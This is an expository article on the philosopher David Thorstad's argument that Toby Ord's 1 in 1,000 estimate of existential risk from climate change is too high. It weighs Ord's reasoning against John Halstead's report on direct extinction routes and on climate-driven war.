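# David Thorstad on climate change as an existential risk in effective altruism

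## The estimates in dispute and what they measure

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with given resources, and then do it. Many of its members give special weight to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The risks they usually list include advanced artificial intelligence (AI), engineered pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. The best-known estimate for climate change comes from *The Precipice* (2020) by Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher and one of the movement's founders. Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe from climate change within a century at 1 in 1,000. The philosopher David Thorstad thinks this figure is much too high.

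Thorstad worked at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, a centre for academic research on how to do good, before becoming an assistant professor at Vanderbilt. His main fields are epistemology and value theory, according to Vanderbilt University's page *David Thorstad*. He has much in common with the people he criticises, including sympathy for consequentialism (the view that acts are right or wrong according to their results) and for maximising expected value. He is sceptical of longtermism (the view that influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time) and of the belief that existential risk is now high.

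In 2022 Thorstad started a blog, first called Ineffective Altruism and later renamed Reflective Altruism. Its series "Exaggerating the risks" covers climate change in Parts 2 to 5, then AI and biological risk. He started with climate because he thinks it is among the easiest of these risks to check against evidence. In Part 2 he argues that Ord's estimate lacks support. In the other three climate posts he draws on John Halstead's *Climate Change & Longtermism*, a book-length report from 2022, to argue that no credible science supports a large estimate of near-term risk.

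### Catastrophe, collapse and extinction

Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as the bad outcome. Suppose heat and famine kill a billion people over a few decades, and the survivors rebuild within two centuries. That would be among the worst events in history. It would fall under global catastrophic risk, the risk of very great harm worldwide from which humanity may still recover, but it would not be an existential catastrophe.

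If civilisation fell back to pre-industrial conditions and industry never returned, people might live on for hundreds of thousands of years. Humanity would not be extinct, but the collapse would still be an existential catastrophe because most of what humanity could have become would be lost. The definition most writers follow, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, covers this case as the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The death of everyone would also be an existential catastrophe, and it is the only one of these cases that falls under extinction risk, the risk that no humans survive.

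A death toll alone does not determine whether a catastrophe is existential. A forum discussion, *I think most climate scientists do not predict human extinction from warming*, covers both Ord's figure and a 2023 estimate by Richards and colleagues, who projected about six billion deaths from starvation by 2100 if warming reached 8 to 12°C or more. The commenter who raises the estimate thinks it is far too high, mainly because Richards and colleagues assumed that farmers would keep using the same area of cropland. Even if the estimate were right, billions of people would survive, and whether the event was existential would depend on what they could rebuild.

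Longtermists consider permanent collapse or extinction far worse than a billion deaths followed by recovery because of how many people might otherwise live in the future. Thorstad opens *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* with Bostrom's estimate of what would be lost. Leaving out space settlement and digital minds, Bostrom puts the expected loss from an existential catastrophe above the value of 10^16 human lives, which is at least ten million times the loss from a billion deaths. If only people now alive counted, the death of everyone would be about eight times as bad as a billion deaths.

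Bostrom's calculation also shows why a small probability can matter so much. A 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 10^16 lives is an expected loss of 10^13 lives, ten thousand times the loss from a certain billion deaths. At 1 in 100,000, the expected loss is 10^11 lives, still a hundred times as large. Thorstad disputes this way of valuing risk reduction, partly because it ignores the other risks humanity would still face. The dispute over Ord's figure doesn't depend on that objection. Anyone who accepts Bostrom's calculation has even more reason to get the probability right and to know which outcome it refers to.

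### Direct and indirect risk

Climate change could contribute to an existential catastrophe directly or indirectly. Direct risk comes from the physical effects of warming, such as heat, crop loss or runaway feedbacks, in which warming sets off further warming. Indirect risk comes from warming making other catastrophes more likely, especially a war between major powers. The boundary between the two is loose, since a famine kills through high prices, closed borders and bad government as well as failed harvests. If drought helped start a war in which one side released an engineered virus, an analyst could reasonably classify the catastrophe under climate, war or pandemics.

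Estimates of the existential risk from climate change can vary a great deal depending on whether they include its contribution to other risks, such as war. Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, report Ord's view that great power war effectively poses more than a percentage point of existential risk over the next century. If climate change were responsible for a tenth of one percentage point, that alone would equal Ord's whole figure for climate. Halstead thinks climate change's share of the war risk is nearer a thousandth. Even a good argument that heat and crop failure cannot kill everyone therefore doesn't settle how much climate change adds to existential risk through war.

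### From emissions to damage

Behind any climate estimate stand three questions: how much greenhouse gas people will emit, how much warming will follow, and how much damage that warming will do. Each answer is uncertain, and the uncertainties multiply. For emissions path E and warming level W, the calculation has this form:

P(catastrophe) = Σ P(E) × P(W given E) × P(catastrophe given W)

The sum includes every combination of emissions and warming. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a very high emissions path has a 1 in 100 chance, extreme warming has a 1 in 10 chance on that path, and catastrophe has a 1 in 100 chance at that level of warming. That combination contributes 1 in 100,000 to the total. Someone who thought the high emissions path was ten times more likely would get 1 in 10,000, even if they agreed with the other two probabilities.

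The highest of the standard emissions scenarios is RCP8.5. RCP stands for "representative concentration pathway", and the number is the extra heating by 2100, in watts per square metre. Researchers once widely used RCP8.5 as the worst case, and some presented it as business as usual. In this scenario carbon dioxide reaches about 900 parts per million in 2100, compared with about 415 when Halstead was writing. He expects current policy to lead instead to something like RCP4.5, a medium-low scenario that reaches about 550. He also thinks people could never burn as much carbon as some studies assume. Those studies put the carbon left in fossil fuels at 5 or even 10 trillion tonnes, while estimates of the recoverable amount run from 1 to 3 trillion.

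The link from emissions to warming depends on climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Since each doubling adds roughly the same amount, a simple approximation is:

eventual warming = S × log₂(C / 280)

Here S is the sensitivity, C is the concentration and 280 parts per million is the pre-industrial level. With a sensitivity of 3°C, a concentration of 550 gives about 3°C of eventual warming and 900 gives about 5°C. With a sensitivity of 4.5°C, the same concentrations give about 4.4°C and 7.6°C. The formula leaves out other greenhouse gases, and the full warming takes centuries. A high sensitivity can therefore cause nearly as much warming as a high emissions path, and the most severe cases combine the two.

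Halstead argues that both parts of this combination have become less likely. He puts the most likely warming on current policy at around 2.7°C, with about a 5% chance of 4°C. He now puts the chance of 6°C, which once seemed to be above 10%, well below 1%. Ord has been more guarded about whether the outlook has improved. In a discussion of *The Precipice Revisited*, his later review of how the risks had changed, he accepted that "mixed" might be a better summary for climate, and said that a long run of unusually hot months increasingly worried him.

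Damage is the hardest of the three to estimate. Some economists add up losses sector by sector, and Halstead reports that for 4°C of warming they find harm equivalent to about 5% of world output. Others work from the behaviour of whole economies, and some of them find about 25%. Both figures are relative to a future without climate change, so people could lose that much and still be richer than they are today. Neither loss is close to a collapse, but there is far less research on warming above about 5°C, and direct existential risk depends almost entirely on those temperatures.

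### The published figures

Ord's climate estimate of 1 in 1,000 appears in a table of his personal estimates for each risk. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that these estimates are neither objective nor precise, and that their "purpose is to show the right order of magnitude". His climate estimate rests largely on the possibility of extreme feedbacks. Halstead uses his own rough models to estimate direct and indirect risk separately.

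The other main estimate comes from 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist organisation that gives careers advice. In its climate profile, the organisation supposes that the direct extinction risk from climate change is about 1 in 10,000, and guesses that the contribution to other existential risks is at most ten times higher.

| Source | Figure | Outcome counted | Period covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 1 in 1,000 | Existential catastrophe from climate change | The next 100 years |
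| Halstead, direct | Hard to get above 1 in 100,000 | Human extinction from the physical effects of warming | All time |
| Halstead, indirect | Best guess about 1 in 100,000; pessimistic case 1 in 1,000 | Existential catastrophe through great power war | None given with the figure; the model draws on risks for this century |
| 80,000 Hours, direct | About 1 in 10,000 | Human extinction | None given with the figure |
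| 80,000 Hours, indirect | At most about 1 in 1,000 | Contribution to other existential risks | None given with the figure |

Ord's 1 in 1,000 and Halstead's direct figure of 1 in 100,000 measure different things. Ord's estimate covers the next century, while Halstead's covers all time. Halstead's figure for the next century alone could only be the same or lower, so the gap over that period is at least as wide as it looks. But Halstead counts only extinction, whereas Ord also counts a collapse that people survive but never recover from. When Halstead discusses Ord's estimate, he restates it as the chance that climate change directly causes extinction, which leaves out unrecovered collapse.

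The size of the disagreement depends on how Ord's 1 in 1,000 divides between extinction and unrecovered collapse. If all of it were extinction, his estimate and Halstead's would differ by a factor of at least 100. If nine-tenths of it were unrecovered collapse, Ord's extinction risk would be 1 in 10,000 and the factor would be at least ten. Either way, they disagree substantially about direct risk. It is less clear that they do about indirect risk, because Halstead also reaches 1 in 1,000 when he makes pessimistic assumptions.

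William MacAskill, another founder of the movement, focuses on whether civilisation could recover from a collapse. Halstead wrote his report as research for MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022), according to his post announcing it, *Climate change and longtermism*. MacAskill doubts that warming alone would cause civilisation to collapse. He worries more about a society that has collapsed for some other reason and has to rebuild in a hotter climate, with much of the easily reached coal already burned. Such a society might never industrialise again. A figure that counted only deaths from warming would omit this danger, which gives a longtermist a reason to leave coal in the ground even if the direct risk of extinction is close to zero.

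All of these writers take climate change seriously. Halstead calls it one of the most important problems in the world and helped to set up a climate fund, but he ranks AI, engineered viruses and nuclear war higher because so few people work on them. Thorstad has said that he is quite concerned about worst cases but finds extinction very unlikely even in those. The public is much more pessimistic. 80,000 Hours begins its profile with the finding that over half of young people worldwide think climate change has doomed humanity.

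Thorstad criticizes Ord's estimate of the existential risk from climate change as too high, but climate change contributes little to Ord's total. Ord puts the total existential risk for the century at about 1 in 6, with 1 in 10 from AI and 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics. Removing climate change would lower the total from about 16.7% to 16.6%.

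## Whether Ord's 1 in 1,000 is supported

Ord looked for a way that warming could end civilisation and found none that convinced him. His 1 in 1,000 is the small probability he kept for whatever he and the climate models might have missed. He explained this in his 2020 interview with Wiblin and colleagues, which came out in the same week as *The Precipice*.

### How Ord reaches his estimate

Ord began with the most extreme possibility, a runaway greenhouse effect that evaporates the oceans. A paper in *Nature* found that no amount of carbon dioxide could cause it, but he was reluctant to rely on a single paper, and a "moist greenhouse" effect with about 40°C of warming remained possible in some models. He expects neither to happen, but he couldn't rule them out as firmly as he had hoped.

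He had also hoped that Earth's history would settle the matter, since the planet has been much hotter without losing its oceans. But he thinks the evidence about ancient climates is not that reliable, and the continents were sometimes arranged very differently. Today's rate of warming may also be unprecedented, though this is hard to tell because measurements of the distant past are often thousands of years apart and could miss a short spike.

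Ord then considered feedbacks, mainly from permafrost and methane clathrates, an ice-like substance on the ocean floor that holds methane. Each contains more carbon than humans have emitted so far, and more than all living things contain. Scientists think most of it will stay where it is or escape over many centuries. Ord accepted this but found no firm upper limit on the release. For scale, he cited estimates that burning 5,000 billion tonnes of fossil carbon, roughly the amount in the clathrates, would cause 9 to 13°C of warming. Halstead is less pessimistic. He estimates that burning all the fossil fuels would most likely cause 7°C of warming, with a 1 in 6 chance of more than 9.5°C.

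Extreme warming might not need a release of that kind. When Ord wrote the book, the standard range for climate sensitivity was 1.5 to 4.5°C. At that range, one or two doublings of carbon dioxide from its pre-industrial level would cause 1.5 to 9°C of warming. Ord doubts that emissions will keep growing exponentially, but he can imagine a new cold war in which a superpower has reasons to emit as much as possible.

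Ord is much less worried about what such temperatures would do to humanity's long-term prospects. At 10°C of warming, parts of the world would become too hot for people to live outdoors, but coasts and high plateaus such as Tibet would suffer less. He looked at models of up to about 20°C of warming and still found substantial habitable areas. Most people might die in such a world, but he points out that nobody would assume a planet with a third of Earth's land could never support a civilisation. He says of extinction or irrevocable collapse, "I just don't know of any effect that could plausibly cause that."

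The remaining argument is that such a large change to the climate might be fatal in a way nobody has foreseen. Ord compares this to nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities could cause. Scientists only identified that danger in the early 1980s, though nuclear weapons had existed since 1945. He says his 1 in 1,000 comes mainly from this kind of ignorance. He doesn't know of a mechanism, but he doesn't think the models are good enough to rule one out.

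Some of Ord's definitions affect what the 1 in 1,000 means. He dates an existential catastrophe to the point of no return, so a collapse centuries from now would count if this century's warming made it unavoidable. He also allows for the efforts he expects people to make, and his total risk of 1 in 6 would be about 1 in 3 if humanity mostly kept ignoring the dangers. He treats climate change's effect on other risks separately, with a very rough guess of 0.1% to 1%, so the danger of a climate-related war can't be used to justify the 1 in 1,000.

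Ord doesn't think his evidence compels anyone to accept his numbers. He published them because words like "serious" would leave readers unsure whether he meant one in a million or something far higher.

### What Thorstad asks for

Thorstad argues in Part 2 that Ord has not supported a number this large. He explains the standard he has in mind in a later post about Ord's pandemic estimates, *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* (Thorstad 2023). He argues there that the probability of an existential catastrophe can be 1 in 10 billion or far lower, and that for most events it is, so someone who proposes 1 in 10,000 needs to give readers a solid argument. He goes through Ord's discussion passage by passage, asking whether each one supports the number or only describes something dangerous.

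The climate estimate does poorly on the same test. If all the risk came from warming above 6°C, and such warming had a 1 in 10 chance, it would have to lead to catastrophe 1 time in 100 for the total risk to be 1 in 1,000. If it had a 1 in 100 chance, it would have to lead to catastrophe 1 time in 10. Most of Ord's evidence concerns how likely extreme warming is. His evidence about habitable land, which bears on whether such warming would lead to catastrophe, is mostly reassuring. He gives no calculation that leads to 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 10,000.

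Thorstad's initial presumption that the risk must be tiny is open to challenge, however. Most events don't alter the climate of the whole planet, perhaps faster than ever before, so they are a poor guide to how surprising a climate catastrophe would be. In his pandemic post, Thorstad imagines COVID-19 happening 10,000 times over, and a commenter replies that the worry is about much deadlier diseases. Similarly, we would learn little about 10°C of warming from a thousand repetitions of 3°C. This objection weakens the presumption, but it doesn't provide an estimate of the risk.

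### Could a prior justify the number?

One reader of Thorstad's climate posts defended Ord by saying he was adjusting a prior, the probability someone assigns before looking at the specific evidence, rather than analysing scenarios in detail. The reader still welcomed Thorstad's criticism because they had seen people treat Ord's guess as authoritative.

This is a fair description of Ord's method, but a prior also needs a basis. One candidate is humanity's survival for about 2,000 centuries. If the risk of extinction in each century is r, then:

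P(surviving 2,000 centuries) = (1 − r)^2000

The chance of surviving this long is about 2 in a billion if the risk is 1% per century, and about 14% if it is 1 in 1,000. The record is therefore strong evidence against the higher risk but only weak evidence against the lower one. But it gives an upper limit for natural risks, which Ord puts at somewhat less than 1 in 2,000 per century. He doesn't extend the argument to risks that humans create, and people have never lived through rapid warming from today's temperatures.

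Even a suitable prior would need adjusting for what researchers have since learned. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the prior chance of a fatal mechanism is 1 in 100, and that research would have had a 90% chance of finding the mechanism if it existed. Finding nothing would lower the probability to about 1 in 1,000, which is Ord's figure. If the prior were 1 in 1,000, the same research would lower it to about 1 in 10,000. Ord doesn't say what prior he started with or how much he adjusted it. Calling his estimate an adjusted prior explains what kind of judgement it is, but doesn't show that it is right.

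### Does permanent collapse make up the difference?

Other commenters correctly point out that Ord's figure includes permanent collapse as well as extinction. This does little to defend the figure, because Ord says he knows of no plausible way for warming to cause an irrevocable collapse either.

Robert Wiblin, one of Ord's interviewers, suggested that if warming made 80% of the habitable land unusable, the remaining farms might feed too few people to sustain modern industry. A world that could never hold more than a billion people might then stagnate permanently. Ord agreed that some populations would be too small, since ten people could not build a space programme, but he doubted that a billion would be. He thought they would at least match what the world had achieved when its population was that size, and they would have plenty of time and the knowledge of modern technology. He also thought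 that only a very extreme event could remove more than half of the habitable land.

Arden Koehler, the other interviewer, replied that a smaller world might still be less likely to fulfil humanity's potential, for instance by settling space. Ord was unsure that the effect would be large but accepted that halving humanity's prospects would be half as bad as an existential catastrophe. That could be a reason for a higher estimate, though nobody in the conversation put a probability on it.

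Ord also attributes most of the remaining risk from natural pandemics to permanent collapse. Thorstad welcomes the clarification but calls it "a way of setting the target that Ord needs to argue for". The same is true for climate. Including collapse clarifies what needs evidence, and Ord's discussion offers little evidence that warming would cause collapse.

### How much room to leave for error

Ord's own argument, that the models may be wrong, is the best defence of his estimate. He had worked on the general problem years earlier with Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg in *Probing the Improbable* (2008). When an analysis finds that a disaster is extremely unlikely, they argue, one also has to consider the chance that the analysis is flawed:

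P(disaster) = P(disaster given a sound analysis) × P(sound) + P(disaster given a flawed analysis) × P(flawed)

If the analysis gives a probability of one in a billion, the part of the risk that comes from the analysis being wrong can easily be the larger one, because people make mistakes far more often than once in a billion attempts. In one of their examples, a safety report gives one in a billion and their own method gives one in a million. Even if there is a 90% chance that the report's figure is the right one to use, the combined estimate is about one in ten million, a hundred times higher than the report's.

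Suppose current climate research shows no risk of existential catastrophe but has a 1 in 10 chance of being badly wrong. If catastrophe followed in 1 in 100 of the cases where the research was wrong, the total risk would be 1 in 1,000; if it followed in 1 in 10,000, the total would be 1 in 100,000. The argument is a good reason to distrust an estimate of one in a billion, but not to prefer 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000. Some errors would also mean the outlook is better than the research suggests, for instance if the models overstate how strongly the climate responds to emissions.

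Nuclear winter is Ord's main evidence that a serious error is possible. People discussed nuclear war for decades before they noticed one of its worst effects. But in *The Precipice Revisited* he writes that, with current arsenals, there is no known scientific pathway from all-out nuclear war to human extinction, "nor a solid story about how it could permanently end civilisation". Nuclear winter could therefore make a war far deadlier, but it is not a known route to existential catastrophe. A single case also can't show how often such surprises occur.

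Gaps in existing research don't settle whether Ord's estimate is right. One forum commenter argues that economic models that leave out war and mass migration can't give a reasonable estimate of the risk of collapse, but adds that this is no reason to think the risk is very high. Ord recommends more research on extreme warming, including a search for mechanisms that appear only at very high temperatures.

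Model error therefore justifies some margin, and 1 in 1,000 is Ord's guess at how large it should be. Thorstad is right that Ord has not shown why it should be that large, but this doesn't mean the true risk is much smaller. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* suggests that uncertainty about even the order of magnitude may still be appropriate after much research. To show that the estimate is too high, Thorstad needs evidence about the risk itself, which is why he turns to Halstead in the rest of his climate posts.

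### Ord's 2024 reassessment

Ord has since concluded that the risk is lower than he thought. In *The Precipice Revisited*, he says the world is clearly not on the RCP8.5 path and is heading somewhere between the lower two of the four original scenarios. The UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has also narrowed its likely range for climate sensitivity from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. Under the old range, there was about a 1 in 6 chance that sensitivity exceeded 4.5°C. The IPCC now thinks it is 95% likely to be below 5°C.

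Together, the two changes roughly halve the eventual warming. RCP8.5 with a sensitivity of 4.5°C gave about 7.6°C. The same formula gives about 3.9°C for a sensitivity of 4°C and 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide, which is near the top of the range Ord now expects.

Ord distinguishes between the reasons for these improvements. People lowered the risk by cutting emissions below what they would otherwise have been. The range for climate sensitivity narrowed because scientists found evidence that the climate was never as likely to respond strongly as they had feared. That evidence gives Ord a reason to think his original estimate was too high, even if it was reasonable given what scientists knew at the time.

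Ord gave no new figure for climate change. How far his estimate of 1 in 1,000 should fall depends on where the risk came from. In 2020 he said it came mainly from unknown mechanisms, while in 2024 he said a lot of it came from the chance of high climate sensitivity. Both could be true if unknown mechanisms are most likely to appear at extreme temperatures. In that case, a tenfold fall in the chance of extreme warming would lower the estimate to about 1 in 10,000. If an unknown mechanism could just as easily appear at 3 or 4°C, the estimate should fall much less.

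A forum commenter thought Ord had left out some bad news. Between its 2014 and 2022 assessments, the IPCC lowered the temperatures at which it expects serious impacts, in some categories by about a degree. The commenter had some doubts about the change because all the estimates had moved in the same direction, and still expected the fall in projected warming to matter more. Ord replied that the change looked like "a serious negative update", though he didn't know exactly what it measured. This was partly why he accepted "mixed" as a better summary.

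Another commenter found the IPCC's risk categories hard to interpret because the IPCC doesn't clearly define a "high" risk and may not have used the term consistently across reports. The categories also don't measure the chance that civilisation permanently collapses. They give reason to expect more harm at 2 or 3°C of warming, but they don't show how far to reduce Ord's original estimate of 1 in 1,000.

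## What the Halstead report shows and leaves out

The report is useful to Thorstad because Halstead searched at length for a way warming could kill everyone and found none he considered at all likely.

Halstead is a longtermist who did some of the research for the climate section of Ord's *The Precipice*. That makes it hard to dismiss his lower figure as hostile, but it also means his estimate and Ord's are not fully independent.

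### The physical routes to extinction

In a runaway greenhouse, water vapour traps more and more heat until the surface reaches about 1,300°C. The usual threshold for a moist greenhouse is an average surface temperature of 67°C, compared with 15°C today. The oceans would then take hundreds of millions of years to escape into space, but crops would die almost everywhere long before that.

Halstead compares several studies of how much carbon dioxide either effect would need. Ramirez and colleagues reached the lowest relevant figure, 3,300 parts per million (ppm), using what they call "the most alarmist assumptions possible". Most of the other figures are above 10,000 ppm. One study produced a moist greenhouse at 1,500 ppm, but for a planet with no land and an ocean only 50 metres deep. Adjusting for this raises the figure to about 4,400 ppm. Halstead therefore treats 3,000 ppm as the minimum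 for a runaway. Burning 3 trillion tonnes of carbon, his worst case, would raise the concentration to about 1,600 ppm.

This margin depends on how much coal people could recover. The resource figures the IPCC uses total more than 12 trillion tonnes of carbon, and burning 10 trillion would raise concentrations above 5,000 ppm. But much of the coal lies in narrow seams more than a kilometre down. Companies would probably have to ignite the seams and pipe out the gas, a technique that has failed commercially for over a century. Halstead says he has little confidence in the estimates of recoverable carbon. Still, interpolating between his figures suggests that reaching 3,000 ppm would require burning nearly twice as much carbon as in his worst case.

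Earth's past offers a second check. About 56 million years ago, the planet was about 17°C warmer than in pre-industrial times, with more than 2,000 ppm of carbon dioxide, and no runaway greenhouse followed. The Sun has brightened since then, but only enough to add about 0.6°C. But warming before the Cretaceous period, which began 145 million years ago, accompanied mass extinctions. Halstead discusses the theory that this was due to the ecology and geography of the time, when the continents formed a single landmass. He also accepts that Earth may have been lucky. One researcher told him there was a 10% chance of a moist or runaway greenhouse if people burned all the fossil fuels. He thought this was too high but used it in his calculations.

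Some scientists worry about feedbacks at much lower temperatures. In a widely cited 2018 paper, Steffen and colleagues suggested that 2°C of warming might commit the planet to a "Hothouse Earth", which their diagram places at about 6°C. Halstead points out that the feedbacks in their table add only 0.47°C by 2100, and that Steffen and colleagues don't explain where the rest of the warming would come from. The world was also about 3°C warmer than pre-industrial in the Pliocene, roughly three million years ago, without entering such a state.

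The cloud feedback is harder to dismiss. In 2019 Schneider, Kaul and Pressel simulated the low clouds that reflect sunlight into space and found that they broke up once carbon dioxide passed about 1,200 ppm, adding 8°C to the 5°C of warming that had already happened. The change took about a month in the simulation, though in reality it would probably take years or decades, and the threshold could be as high as 2,200 ppm. Climate scientists disagree about whether the result is plausible. Ancient temperature records can't resolve the disagreement, because the best samples from the relevant period are about 4,000 years apart.

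Halstead expects a world 13°C warmer to be horrific. Outdoor work would be nearly impossible in the tropics and would fall by about half in temperate regions. Farming would survive in places such as Canada and Russia, but his best guess is that billions of people would starve, though his summary mentions only hundreds of millions. He thinks civilisation would survive "albeit greatly diminished", in a climate that would stay extreme for tens of thousands of years. This is the closest he comes to describing an existential catastrophe. Nobody has studied the question in depth, and he says he is very uncertain.

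Crop failure and heat stress look less dangerous at the temperatures researchers have studied most. At 4°C of warming, projections still show more food per person than today, because farming improves faster than climate change damages it. Even at 10°C, the main food-producing regions would stay below the temperatures that kill their crops, and it would take more than 20°C to destroy food production there. Sherwood and Huber found in 2010 that 12°C of warming would expose most people to lethal heat where they now live. Higher latitudes and altitudes would escape, so Halstead doesn't think heat alone could cause extinction.

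He also considers whether climate change, together with deforestation, hunting and pollution, could destroy the ecosystems that farming needs. He calls this risk minimal because most recorded extinctions have happened on islands, the number of species in a typical local area has stayed stable, and forests are growing in many regions. This is good evidence against a collapse already under way, but weaker evidence about what would happen at 10°C of warming, since all of it comes from a world that has warmed by little more than one degree.

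### How the extinction models work

The physical evidence gives thresholds rather than probabilities, so Halstead first estimates the chance that people will ever burn all 3 trillion tonnes of carbon. He imagines that clean technology stalls indefinitely while coal extraction makes dramatic progress, and puts the chance at about 1 in 500,000. He then tries three ways of getting from extreme emissions to extinction.

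| Route | Chance of the emissions | Chance of extinction if they occur | Risk over all time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moist or runaway greenhouse | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 5 million |
| Warming of about 10°C, treated as fatal | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 6 | About 1 in 3 million |
| Cloud feedback, treated as fatal | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 200,000 |

The published figure of 1 in 100,000 is therefore a rounded upper bound, higher than the result of any of the three calculations. Even their sum, which would count some futures twice, is only about 1 in 180,000.

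Halstead is deliberately pessimistic about the effects of emissions. He treats 10°C of warming as fatal although he can't see how it would kill everyone, and he treats the cloud feedback as fatal although he expects civilisation to survive it. His assumptions about the emissions themselves are less cautious. His model includes a 1 in 1,000 chance that people would burn all the fossil fuels if technology stagnated, but one of his reviewers thought 1 in 100 was more plausible. Using that figure would make the first two results ten times higher. If it also raised the chance of passing 1,200 ppm tenfold, the cloud calculation would give 1 in 20,000, five times his stated ceiling.

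The model also covers only one of the two ways Halstead thinks people might burn all the fossil fuels. The other is explosive economic growth, perhaps driven by advanced AI. He argues that such an economy would probably solve climate change cheaply, and he calls the chance of a civilisation-destroying outcome slim but gives no number.

Published projections support the claim that extreme emissions are unlikely, but not the precise odds. Halstead infers from one set of projections that the chance of reaching 1,200 ppm before 2100 is probably below 0.1%. If it were exactly 0.1% and his other cloud assumptions held, the risk of extinction would be 1 in 2,000, half Ord's figure. Halstead's much lower result comes from his own judgement about coal and technology.

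The outlook for warming has changed little since Halstead wrote. The United Nations Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* projected about 2.8°C this century on current policies, and 2.3 to 2.5°C if countries carried out their pledges in full. Halstead's figure for current policy was 2.7°C. This is good evidence that his central forecast was sound, but it doesn't show whether the chance of extreme emissions is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000.

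### From failed harvests to war

In Halstead's indirect model, warming damages crops, the damage causes civil conflict, and the conflict spreads until major powers are at war. That war then leads to an existential catastrophe, mostly through AI, engineered pathogens or unforeseen technologies.

There is less evidence for the later steps in the chain. Around 40% of workers in India and Pakistan are in agriculture, so severe crop losses there would affect many people. Researchers agree that climate has so far been a much weaker cause of civil conflict than poverty or a weak state, but they disagree about the future. Taken at face value, one prominent estimate implies that 2°C of warming would raise the risk of civil conflict by about 50%, and 4°C by about 100%. Halstead thinks this estimate is too high by at least a factor of two, partly because the data come mainly from Africa.

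On how civil conflict could lead to war between states, he cites a 2008 study of refugees by Idean Salehyan. For two neighbouring countries that are not both democracies, the baseline risk of a military dispute was about 1.2%, and an extra 100,000 refugees raised it by around one percentage point. However, such disputes include threats that never lead to fighting, and most people who flee bad weather stay in their own country.

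Halstead assumes that all the risk comes from conflicts between India and Pakistan and between India and China. He doesn't see how warming would much affect a war between the United States and China over Taiwan, or between the United States and Russia over NATO expansion. In his pessimistic case, climate change accounts for a third of the risk of civil conflict in India and Pakistan, and civil conflict accounts for a fifth of the risk of war between them. Climate change would then account for about one-fifteenth of the risk of that war. He also assumes that a conflict between India and Pakistan accounts for 10 to 30% of the existential risk from great power war, depending on the technology involved.

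These assumptions can be combined with Ord's view that great power war adds about one percentage point of existential risk. Taking 20% as the Indian-Pakistani share:

0.01 × 0.20 × 1/15 ≈ 1 in 7,500

Halstead's pessimistic result is 1 in 1,000, so his other inputs must be even more pessimistic. His best guess is about 1 in 100,000. He warns that there is essentially no research on many of the model's inputs.

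Leaving out wars between the largest powers makes a big difference. Suppose climate change caused just 1% of Ord's percentage point by worsening relations among the United States, Russia and China. That would add 1 in 10,000 to the risk, ten times Halstead's best guess. A local conflict can clearly draw in powers that have no climate-related dispute of their own. Halstead mentions Syria, where the United States and Russia backed opposing sides in a civil war that some scholars link to drought. That link is heavily disputed, and he judged the risk of open war between the two countries to be small even then.

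Halstead's pessimistic figure of 1 in 1,000 should be compared with Ord's guess of 0.1% to 1% for climate change's effect on other risks, not with Ord's separate climate estimate, which happens to be the same number. The pessimistic figure is at the bottom of Ord's range, and Halstead's best guess is at least a hundred times below that range.

### What critics say is missing

When Thorstad announced his blog in the post *New blog*, a reader complained that he was judging one effective altruist against another instead of comparing both with mainstream climate research. Thorstad replied that Ord's estimate was the first case study in a longer series. That explains why he discussed Ord's estimate, but not why he used Halstead's report to assess it. A better reply is that the physical thresholds in the report come from climate scientists. The complaint is still fair about the probabilities, which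 are Halstead's own.

Expert review only partly makes up for this. Halstead thanks 19 reviewers, including the climate scientists Dan Lunt and Andrew Watson and the heat stress researcher Matthew Huber. But the report didn't go through a journal's peer review, and one critic asked him to publish the reviewers' comments, as the IPCC does. Halstead himself mentions a disagreement over the chance of burning all the fossil fuels, but without the comments, readers can't tell whether there were others as important.

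Another commenter disputed Halstead's treatment of the moist greenhouse, arguing that a planet could enter that state within 4 to 40 years, so it could happen this century and Ord's estimate was justified. Halstead agreed that the section needed revision, since someone else had also raised problems with it, but he still thought Ord's figure was too high. The speed of the transition matters less than whether people can emit enough carbon to trigger it.

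The most serious omission concerns chains of failures. In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Luke Kemp and colleagues argue that researchers have neglected the worst outcomes of climate change, including conflict, political instability and financial crises that make one another worse. They call for research on how such failures could combine but don't estimate the probability of extinction. Critics of Halstead's report asked why it ignored this paper and similar ones. He replied that the papers don't engage with contrary research and rely heavily on "planetary boundaries", the idea that there are safe limits to how far people can disturb the Earth system. He argues against this idea at length.

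This doesn't fully answer the critics, because a cascade can happen without a planetary boundary. Halstead does model one cascade, from crops to war. But all three of his extinction calculations begin with extreme emissions, so they exclude a permanent collapse that starts at 3 or 4°C. If societies are more fragile than he thinks, most of the risk could come from those temperatures, because they are much more likely than higher ones.

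Halstead's evidence that societies would cope at 4°C comes largely from economic models, so it is open to the objection in *The most important climate change uncertainty* that models can't measure the risk of a collapse they leave out. He accepts that the models he prefers omit tipping points and conflict and probably underestimate the damage. Only two of the six models he reviews put a value on deaths and illness beyond their economic cost. Criticism of such models continues, for instance in the University of Exeter's *Recalibrating Climate Risk* (2026).

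Even a very pessimistic economic result falls well short of collapse. One study that Halstead distrusts found a 5% chance that 4°C of warming would cut world output by 60%. If average income would otherwise have quadrupled by then, people would still be 60% richer than today. But this calculation assumes that markets and governments keep working, which the critics doubt.

### How far Ord's figure is too high

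Halstead's ceiling leaves out permanent collapse, which Ord counts, but this difference matters little for extreme warming. The risk from any route that requires 1,200 ppm can't exceed the chance of reaching 1,200 ppm, even if permanent collapse always follows. Halstead puts that chance at about 1 in 100,000 over all time. If the reviewer's correction also applies here, the chance is about 1 in 10,000. Ord's figure is therefore ten to a hundred times too high for these routes.

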